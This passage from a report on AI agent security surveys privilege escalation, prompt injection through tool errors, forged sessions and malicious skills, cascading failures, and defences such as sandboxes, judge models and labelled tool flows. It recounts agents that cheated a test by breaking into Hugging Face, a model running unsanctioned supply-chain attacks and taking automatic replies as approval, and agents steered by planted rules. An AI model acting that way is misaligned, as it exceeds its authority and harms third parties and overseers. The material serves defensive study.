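| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently, such as a log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |

Nine of the 116 mechanisms are also labeled "novel", for problems specific to agents. Li and colleagues consider the degraded mechanisms the most dangerous, because the system looks protected. Only four of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact are protections, and all four are at the boundary between the agent and the machine. None of the eight mechanisms in the identity and privilege subsystem, which matters most for escalation, carried over intact.

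Documentation often doesn't show whether code enforces a limit or the model is simply told to respect it. To find out, Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Each run began in a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed whether the runtime would block an action regardless of what a model chose. In others, a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the actions, with five runs for each setting. The researchers judged the outcome from the state of the container rather than the agent's report.

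The main finding on access is that checks are built into individual tools. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the agent's most permissive mode, but its shell tool, which runs commands, could write to the same place. When the real model controlled the agent, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. In their most permissive modes, Claude Code's and Codex CLI's file tools did not refuse the write. In stricter modes, Claude Code asked for approval, and Codex CLI relied on a sandbox enforced by the kernel, which covers every tool because they all have to go through the kernel.

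Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command reached an internal machine under all three agents. When the real model chose what to do, Codex CLI's agent reached that machine in all five runs, Gemini CLI's in one of five and Claude Code's in none. Claude Code's agent never tried, although a shell command would have worked. All three agents ran the same model, so the difference probably came from each product's instructions and tools.

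Passwords and keys were also exposed, because developers often keep them in environment variables and a program could read those of any other program run by the same user. When asked to read one such secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's agent printed it in four. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, again because of the model's own behavior.

The experiments confirmed the earlier verdict for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed it from missing to degraded for two. The other verdicts have weaker support, and 84 of the 116 rest on analysis alone. "Missing" means that the researchers found no counterpart, though one could exist. Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing if the 84 verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones. But they chose which mechanisms to test rather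 than sampling at random, so that rate may not apply to the 84.

The experiments also covered only three agents, one model and particular product versions, without a person at the keyboard. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. Li and colleagues report no attack success rates, so their results show where nothing would stop an attack but not how often one would work. The total of 65 also needs some care because it counts a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege boundary. The host's protections, including memory limits and file permissions, still apply to the agent from outside.

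### Untrusted text that steers the agent

Prompt injection is a form of privilege escalation because it lets whoever wrote a text use the authority of the agent that reads it. The text can come from less obvious sources than web pages and emails, including error messages and saved sessions. When a tool call fails, an agent typically gets a written message where a program would get an error code, so whoever controls the message can influence what the agent does next. To test saved sessions, Li and colleagues placed a forged record in the session files of three coding agents. When the sessions resumed, each agent loaded the record as though the user had typed it, in all eight of its runs. An attacker would need write access to the user's files to do this, so the attack only extends access they already have.

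A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock, but when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. An agent with the wrong time could treat an expired credential as valid or make changes during a period when its owner had forbidden them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the same kind of escalation in ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that operates a computer for its user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in the product. CAISI's testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent through the text it read. Under certain circumstances, the combination would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available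 to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time, which is enough for an attacker who can try again.

### Malicious extensions

Assistants like OpenClaw gain new abilities from skills, which are written instructions, often with programs attached. Online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. A skill for checking the weather doesn't need to read email, but few agents enforce separate permissions for each skill, so installing one can give its author much of the access the user gave the agent. In February 2026, VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills.

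Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on four agents of this type. Five used a malicious skill, and the other eleven used messages sent through a chat service. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to the same state before every test. A kernel monitor recorded what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table leaves out attacks that did not apply to a particular agent.

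| Agent | Design | Successful skill attacks | Successful message attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose assistant | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| IronClaw | Rewrite that puts security first | 0 of 1 | 7 of 11 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small program | 4 of 4 | 3 of 11 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 5 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

NemoClaw's sandbox around the whole agent kept attackers away from stored credentials and the agent's own program files. But every malicious skill succeeded, because the skill was inside the sandbox with the data it targeted. Most of the skill attacks failed on IronClaw because it lacked the features they needed. None of the four agents stopped one user from extracting another user's data, or an attacker from using the agent to message people it had no reason to contact.

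Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings, so a careful expert could secure the agents better. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, which shows that a weakness exists but gives little evidence of how reliably an attacker could exploit it. Most of the tests ran on an open model from the Qwen family. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw attacks with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, some after rewording, though one failed with GPT-5.5 within the test's budget. This supports their view that the weaknesses come mainly from how developers build the agents and less from which model they choose.

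They also report that OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities by May 2026, about six months after its release. Five were critical and 41 were high severity. The count reflects how many people were examining a very popular program as well as how badly it was built, and doesn't show how many users were attacked.

### Authority passed whole to sub-agents

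Agents often split a job among sub-agents, each running its own loop. One might search the web while another edits files. The web searcher does not need to change files, and it is the most likely to encounter a malicious instruction because it reads pages written by strangers.

Li and colleagues tested whether sub-agents inherit their parent's ability to write outside the project folder. They ran the test five times in each of three permission modes on each of three coding agents. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write there exactly when its parent could, so delegation neither widened nor narrowed access. If an attacker uses a web page to hijack a sub-agent that searches the web, they also get the parent's file permissions and can try to influence other agents through the sub-agent's report.

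Operating systems also pass authority on by default, but they give programmers established ways to drop rights first. Web browsers use these to confine the code that handles each page. Claude Code can give sub-agents their own permissions, according to product documentation cited by Li and colleagues. The 45 runs tested one kind of access, so they do not rule out that a developer could set up narrower access.

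### Agents that exceed their scope to finish a task

An agent can also escalate its privileges without an attacker's involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have had no internet access obtained it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. It later quarantined the model behind most of the activity, a model it had never intended to release.

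The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced it. The difficulty of the test made the cheating worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked.

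Many of the agents already had the correct answer but had wrongly concluded that the scoring also checked how they found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, even though this could not raise their scores. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

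OpenAI had also weakened the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test machines shared an internal service that, much like Hardy's compiler, had access its users lacked, in this case to the internet. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, meaning whether the model pursues what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. This explanation of the causes comes largely from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only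 at 7–13 July.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested whether a newer model would also leave its scope. It gave OpenAI models a security task in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

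AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so these figures don't describe the product that customers use. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

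Astra may also have attacked because it suspected that its targets were simulated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper on the experiment, acknowledges that this may explain part of the increase in attacks over earlier models. But Astra frequently attacked when it was very unsure whether the targets were simulated, and an agent that does this will sometimes attack a real system. The paper adds that Astra's written reasoning may have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause.

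In its own tests, OpenAI found the opposite ranking, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This is consistent with Astra's lower rate of serious flags in the coding simulation. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI simulated everyday programming and AISI set a security task with some of the protections removed. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

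Unclear instructions may also contribute. In a separate exercise, AISI ran seven models on simulated networks 122 times, and Sol took two actions outside the permitted range. The instructions named systems that were out of bounds, but OpenAI notes that they did not explain how the agents could use the live internet connection. AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

Whether an agent can gain extra access that would help with its task depends on its skill, which has risen quickly. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had told the models to attack, disabled their safeguards and left the network without human defenders, so the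 result shows ability, not inclination. That ability still matters for agents that exceed their scope, because narrow permissions offer less protection when an agent can break out of them.

### Is this ordinary insider risk?

Companies already deal with employees who misuse their legitimate access, sometimes because outsiders trick them. Security teams call this insider risk, and agents may be another case of it. Much of the evidence fits this view. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and compare its manipulation to phishing. Li and colleagues class several well-known attacks on agents as old attacks with new names. The Hugging Face agents resemble employees who cut corners to meet an impossible target. On this view, companies should limit agents' access and watch for misuse, as they already do with staff.

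That is sound advice about access, but agents are less comparable to employees in their judgement. A clerk who reads "send me the keys" in a stranger's letter knows that it didn't come from her manager, although a good forgery might fool her. An agent's model can confuse a stranger's instructions with its manager's even when nothing is forged. Employees also know that they could lose their jobs or be prosecuted. Agents don't face those penalties, and the training meant to make them behave had reinforced some of the cheating that led to the Hugging Face break-in. People investigating an employee can usually rely on logs that the employee couldn't edit, but Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own session records in their most permissive mode.

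AI agents are also harder to vet than job candidates. An employer can learn something about how a candidate will behave by checking their record. In September 2026, OpenAI and AISI both published tests of whether Astra stays within its scope, but they disagreed about whether it did so better or worse than the previous model.

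## How does one fault spread through a machine and to others?

A damaged file or a wrong setting can affect programs that the agent never touched. Cutting the links between machines can stop a cascading failure, in which a fault spreads from one machine to another, but not a common-cause failure, in which machines fail because they all have the same defect.

### Inside one machine

Programs on a computer share its memory, disk and processor time, and an agent can use these up without breaking any rule. Suppose it starts a background process that never stops writing to a log. Eventually the disk fills, and other programs fail when they try to save. Their error messages report that the disk is full but don't identify the process that filled it, so the user may spend time looking in the wrong place.

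*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server and permission to run any command. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The setup did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, and the study did not measure failure rates, so its cases show only that such failures can happen.

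One researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch the file for staleness. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and conflicts between the scripts, but it left the existing two running. In another case, two agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher, and their records grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the owner's mail server stopped working. Ten such attachments would use only a small part of the 20 gigabytes each agent had, so the emails probably exceeded a lower limit somewhere in the mail system.

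When an agent changes a setting to get its own task working, any problem this causes may not appear until the next restart, because many programs read their settings only when they start. Other changes take effect immediately. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent she did not own to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the email setup on its machine, and did so once she approved. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

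A fault can persist indefinitely in an agent's saved notes. OpenClaw stores an agent's instructions in files that it adds to the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit those files. If one of them wrongly lists a live database as a test copy, that mistake is in the input to every later decision. Restarting the agent doesn't remove the mistake, as it would many ordinary software faults, because the agent loads the same file again.

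Shapira and colleagues also showed how a note can carry someone else's instructions. A researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to a set of rules for running the chat server, which the researcher could keep editing. The agent refused to act on the planted rules about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to a second agent without being asked.

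### From one agent to another

When agents divide up a job, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Suppose one agent surveys a disk and reports that a folder is unused. A second plans a clean-up based on the report, and a third deletes the folder as planned. Unless somebody designed a check into the process, no agent looks at the folder again before the third deletes it.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways in which a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all:

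- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's mistake becomes the basis for the next agent's work.
- **Communication failures:** agents misunderstand, lose or ignore each other's messages.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents endorse a confident error instead of checking it.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** agents act on wrong assumptions about what the others know or will do.
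- **Mixed motives:** agents pursue separate targets that conflict, to the organisation's cost.

In one example of a cascade, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. The examples are invented, so they show how faults can spread but not how often this happens.

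Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured how far one false statement spreads in *From Spark to Fire* (2026). They tested six widely used frameworks for running teams of agents by putting an outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the agent that started the work. In five of the six, every agent repeated the notice or relied on it, and giving an agent the role of reviewer did not reliably prevent this. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

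These results probably overstate the danger from an ordinary mistake, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. When the researchers instead sent a false claim as a plain message, it usually didn't spread. It corrupted the final result less than 12% of the time for nearly every framework and type of task, but 46.7% of the time for MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems. Presenting the claim as company policy or something similarly official raised the rate to at least 85% in five frameworks and to between 32% and 52% in the sixth.

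The agents resisted stray errors fairly well but did badly with errors that looked official. This is a problem for agents that control an operating system, because much of what they read looks official. A configuration file or a report from a system service has the same format whether its contents are right or wrong.

Agents can also correct a wrong input, and some do it more than others. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict how an error affects a whole team from the behaviour of its members. They ran teams of agents on the same questions with and without an injected error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They combined these measurements according to which agent passed its work to which. Across six ways of organising a team and three Qwen models, the predicted amount of spread had a rank correlation of 0.84 with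 the measured amount, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. A method that skipped the individual agents and predicted the final effect directly reached 0.47.

The method also helped with repairs. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent it identified as weakest raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, while increasing the amount of text processed by 16%. But these teams answered factual questions, and another language model scored the errors. Nobody seems to have made the same measurements on agents that change files and settings, whose errors alter the machine as well as the next message.

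Retries can also spread faults. Suppose an agent calls a tool, the tool calls a service and the service calls a database. If the database is slow and each of the three callers makes up to three attempts, one request from the agent can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the database, which slows it further for everyone. Programmers usually set the number of retries in advance, but with an agent, the model's output may determine how long the retries continue, or the agent may switch to a new plan that calls more tools.

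The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical case of this. A small flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail, and the agents invent results that other agents accept as true.

*Agents of Chaos* describes milder cases of this looping. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for about an hour before they ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

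Agents sometimes limited a problem instead of spreading it. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests about files looked like attempted manipulation, and the second agent said it would stop complying. But the researchers found no record of this decision in the second agent's saved notes, so it may not have lasted. In another test, an agent refused to publish a message designed to spread harmful instructions to other agents.

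### How large a cascade can grow

A simple model shows why some faults stay small. Let R be the average number of other components that each failed component brings down. One initial failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Expected number of failed components |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
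| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The expected total is most sensitive to changes in R when R is close to 1. Adding a few dependencies to a loosely connected system might raise R from 0.5 to 0.6 and the expected total from 2 to 2.5. In a tightly connected system, a similar change could raise R from 0.9 to 1, where the formula has no finite answer.

If R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the one before, and the cascade can grow until the size of the system limits it. But if R is 1.1 and the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, about four in five cascades die out early. A system like this could absorb several faults and look safe, although any of them might have brought down a large part of it.

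Xie and colleagues derive a comparable threshold for false statements among agents:

R ≈ βρ/δ

Here β is the chance that a statement in one agent's output leads a connected agent to adopt it in the next round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the statement in a given round. The density of connections between agents is ρ, which equals k if every agent reads the output of k others. When the researchers fitted the model to their experiments, δ was between 0 and 0.025. Agents almost never dropped the false statement after adopting it, so even sparse connections could keep it spreading.

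This threshold applies to whether an error grows, not how far it can reach. In a one-way chain of agents, ρ is zero because no message comes back, but a false statement can still pass from the first agent to the last.

Both formulas also rely on averages, and computers have a few components that nearly everything else needs. Most programs could crash without affecting anything else, which would keep the average R low, but a kernel crash would still stop the whole machine. In the AgentOS proposal, nearly everything else would also need the agent layer.

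### Faults that many machines share

Agents on separate computers can fail together without exchanging a message. If a provider replaces the model behind a service, every agent that calls the service will use the new model from its next request, even if nothing has changed on the users' machines. A faulty update or extension affects a computer only after the computer downloads it, but the download is often automatic. If the provider goes offline, every agent that needs its model stops working. On a machine built like AgentOS, the user might then be unable to do much unless the agent layer kept a spare model on the machine.

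Average losses don't reveal the risk of many machines failing together. If a million machines each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, the expected loss is one machine. The expected loss is the same if they share a single defect that has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling them all that day.

| | Independent faults | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
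| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of at least ten failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that all million fail | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

If a shared defect makes a million machines fail at once, there won't be enough technicians or spare computers, and the people who would normally help may have lost their own machines. A shared defect is also harder to detect in advance. When faults are independent, a fleet that large has a failure on most days, which the owner can investigate. A fleet with a shared defect will probably run without failures until the day all the machines fail together. A million trouble-free machines are therefore weak evidence of safety if they all run the same model on the same inputs.

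Using different models should help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, which is a concern because people will want to use those models.

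*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. Each model answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, five times. Among pairings of answers in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs of models. For the most similar pair, asking the second model for its own answer would have seemed to confirm the mistake nearly half the time. These results on science questions may not carry over to decisions about files.

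Even a modest overlap between two agents' errors weakens the second agent as a check on the first. Suppose each agent makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, and the system acts only if they agree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one decision out of 10,000. If a tenth of each agent's errors are shared, both will be wrong in about 11 out of 10,000. Shared errors also limit the benefit of having several models vote.

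Agents can share a flawed method as well as a model. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim were true, and then treated their agreement with each other as extra confirmation.

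### CrowdStrike and AWS

Conventional automation has already produced failures of both kinds. CrowdStrike sells security software, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a faulty configuration file, which caused that part to read beyond the end of its data. When an ordinary program does this, usually only that program crashes, but the same error in the kernel crashes the whole machine. Many computers loaded the file again when they restarted, and crashed again.

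Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to cancel or delay services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did little for machines that crashed before they could receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The machines failed from a common cause and did not pass the fault to one another, but the disruption then spread through the organisations that depended on them.

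The October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began with a much smaller fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Several copies of the software ran independently so that one could take over if another failed. One copy fell behind and, relying on an outdated check that its set of addresses was the latest, overwrote a newer set. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the record for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it manually.

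Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted nearly twelve hours more. While the addresses were missing, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost its working connections to them. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-establish a very large number of these connections. The work took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines.

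In a metastable failure, a system stays broken after the original cause has gone because its own activity keeps it overloaded. The system can't recover until somebody reduces the load. Agents that respond to failure by retrying or making new plans could keep a system overloaded in the same way.

Some of AWS's protective measures also made the outage worse. Health checks failed on working equipment because new servers had entered service before receiving their network settings. The automation responded by removing usable capacity until engineers turned that response off. The outage affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

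AWS had designed its customer support system to bypass an internal account service if that service didn't respond. In a smaller fault, the service responded with invalid information instead, and the support system locked out legitimate customers. An agent that makes a mistake will often return a plausible answer too, so a safeguard that waits for an error message or silence would miss it.

The two cases show that a small defect can do enormous damage when many systems depend on the faulty component or have their own copy of it. They don't show how often agents would introduce such defects, since both involved fixed code. Agents may also fail differently. A million agents that receive the same bad input might not all respond the same way, so a shared fault could disable only some of them. But that variability would make the fault harder to reproduce, and engineers would be less sure that they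 had removed it.

### Has an agent caused a system-wide cascade?

No published account appears to document a system-wide cascade of failures that started with an agent's mistake. The accidental deletions since 2025 destroyed a person's files or a company's data, and some of the losses were serious, but there is no sign that they made a series of other systems fail. The planted rules in *Agents of Chaos* did reach a second agent, but that was in a laboratory.

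The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came closer, because agents at one company ran code on dozens of servers at another. But the agents attacked those servers directly, and the failure did not spread to them from something they relied on.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Few agents yet control a component that many other systems need, and the agent features in Windows are recent and largely optional. It might also be hard to tell that an agent caused a cascade. Shapira and colleagues point out that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's, and a company may not publish enough detail about a short outage for outsiders to work out the cause.

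## Which limits hold whatever the agent decides?

The usual test for a limit on an untrusted program comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The test applies to a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. The monitor must meet three criteria: no program can get around it, the programs it checks cannot alter it, and it is small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

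An operating system's permission check comes close to holding whatever the agent decides, because programs cannot bypass it and the hardware keeps them out of the kernel's memory. Verifying that the kernel works correctly is harder. The developers of seL4, a very small kernel, proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires, but the Windows and Linux kernels are far too large for such a proof.

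Li and colleagues applied the criteria to eleven kinds of defence for agents. The table gives their main results.

| Defence | Cannot be bypassed | Cannot be altered | Can be verified in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, or markers around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
| Interception of tool calls, data tracking, limits on tools | Yes | Yes | Partly |
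| Formally checked policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each "yes" applies only to the actions that the defence covers. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes to files outside the project folder, but the agent could change the same files through the shell.

### Instructions in the prompt

Developers often put rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. For example, they might instruct the agent to stay in one folder. But the model receives both the rule and a stranger's email as text, and it may follow either. Steinder and Franke conclude that the platform must enforce such rules because a prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow them.

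Spotlighting, a common technique, puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of spotlighting on two current models. Without the markers, the attack failed on both models, so spotlighting could not improve the result. With the markers, one model made the attacker's payment in two of 20 cases. The sample is too small to show that spotlighting does harm, but the test gives no reason to rely on it.

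Other prompting defences work better on some models than others. According to *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), a defence that halves successful attacks on Claude Haiku may not reduce them at all on Llama 3.1 8B.

Training has helped more. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a standard attack worked on DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time with no added defence. Training makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't prevent any particular action, so if the model follows a malicious instruction, something else has to stop the tool call.

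### A second model as judge

Claude Code and Codex CLI can both ask a second model to approve an action before they run it. Li and colleagues tested each product with five kinds of failed reply from that model, including malformed text, a dropped connection and silence. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. If a monitor allowed actions whenever it failed, an attacker could get past it by making it crash.

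The researchers also tested harmless actions, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. The judge refused the other one because it classified the action as irreversible destruction of a test file. The refusal message said the agent could try another tool.

Both judges read the proposed action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's judge also reads tool output and the agent's justification, and its verdict goes into a file the agent can change. An attacker who controls what the agent reads may therefore also be able to influence the judge. Li and colleagues did not try to make either judge approve a harmful action, so they haven't shown how easily this would work.

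Other products use a model to screen incoming text for malicious instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested two such filters, DeBERTa and PromptArmor. With either filter, 7.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.5% without a defence. But agents completed 90% of their legitimate tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa.

In *AutoDojo*'s tests, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated specifically for the test still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attack had with no filter.

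A second model can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. But it doesn't qualify as a reference monitor, because people cannot verify in advance how it will respond to text it has never seen.

### Permissions for one task

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. In the mortgage example, the rules might allow the agent to read the tax return and to send email only to the lender's address. Progent would block an attempt to email the return to a stranger. It blocks any call that no rule allows and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try another approach.

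Writing these rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. The agent may later find information, such as an address in a document, that requires new rules. The model then proposes revised rules, but if an attacker wrote the document, they could influence the revision.

Fixed code handles this risk by comparing the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the revised policy P′ allows. Progent accepts the revision automatically only if

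A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. Anything broader needs approval, from a person or from a rule set in advance. In the developers' tests, only 6% of revisions were broader.

The comparison guarantees that permissions cannot grow unnoticed, but the first set may still be wrong. If the model misunderstands the original request, fixed code will enforce permissions based on that misunderstanding. Organisations can reduce this risk by writing permanent rules, which Progent applies first and task-specific rules cannot override.

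### Sandboxes and quotas

A sandbox enforced by the kernel restricts every tool, including the shell, so it does well on Anderson's criteria. But its rules are usually coarse, such as which folder the agent may write to or which address it may contact. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a manipulated agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. Progent's rule about the lender's address covers some of what a sandbox would miss.

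Quotas limit how much an agent can do, regardless of whether it should do it. Linux can cap the files and memory of a single process, or the processor time and memory of a group of processes. A disk quota would stop a runaway log from filling the disk.

Li and colleagues listed six resource-accounting mechanisms and found no counterpart to any of them inside the agents they studied. The missing limits include caps on network traffic, on how many levels of sub-agents can be created, and on tokens. Tokens cost money, and the host's quotas don't count them either. Sharma and Shah propose separate budgets for the model's reasoning and its actions. Without them, an agent waiting for a remote model can look idle to the operating system while running up a bill.

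For a deletion quota to work, the kernel would also have to count files rather than commands, because one shell command can delete an entire folder. A limit of ten files a minute would have allowed about 17 deletions during the alleged loss of 48,000 files in 103 seconds, but a limit of ten commands a minute might not have helped.

### How labels stop an untrusted email

In mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that programs and ordinary users cannot override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a framework called SEAgent. Each tool is labelled in advance with what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. SEAgent then records which tools have passed information to the agent and checks each new tool call against rules about the paths that information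 takes.

An email might contain instructions for an agent to fetch its user's SSH keys and send them to a stranger. Labels on the inbox tool mark its output as external and unfiltered. When the email arrives, SEAgent records a path from the inbox tool to the agent, without needing to recognise that the email is malicious.

If the model follows the email, it first calls a tool to read the keys. SEAgent's example rules allow this because, after contact with unfiltered content, they restrict writing and running things but not reading. SEAgent adds the file-reading tool to its record, along with labels that mark the tool's output as personal and highly sensitive.

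The model then proposes an email containing the keys. SEAgent finds a path from the file-reading tool, through the agent, to the email tool. One of its rules forbids that path for sensitive personal data, so SEAgent blocks the email and warns the user. A second rule forbids actions that are at least moderately sensitive after the agent has received unfiltered external content. That rule would also block the email if the email tool's labels rate sending as at least moderately sensitive.

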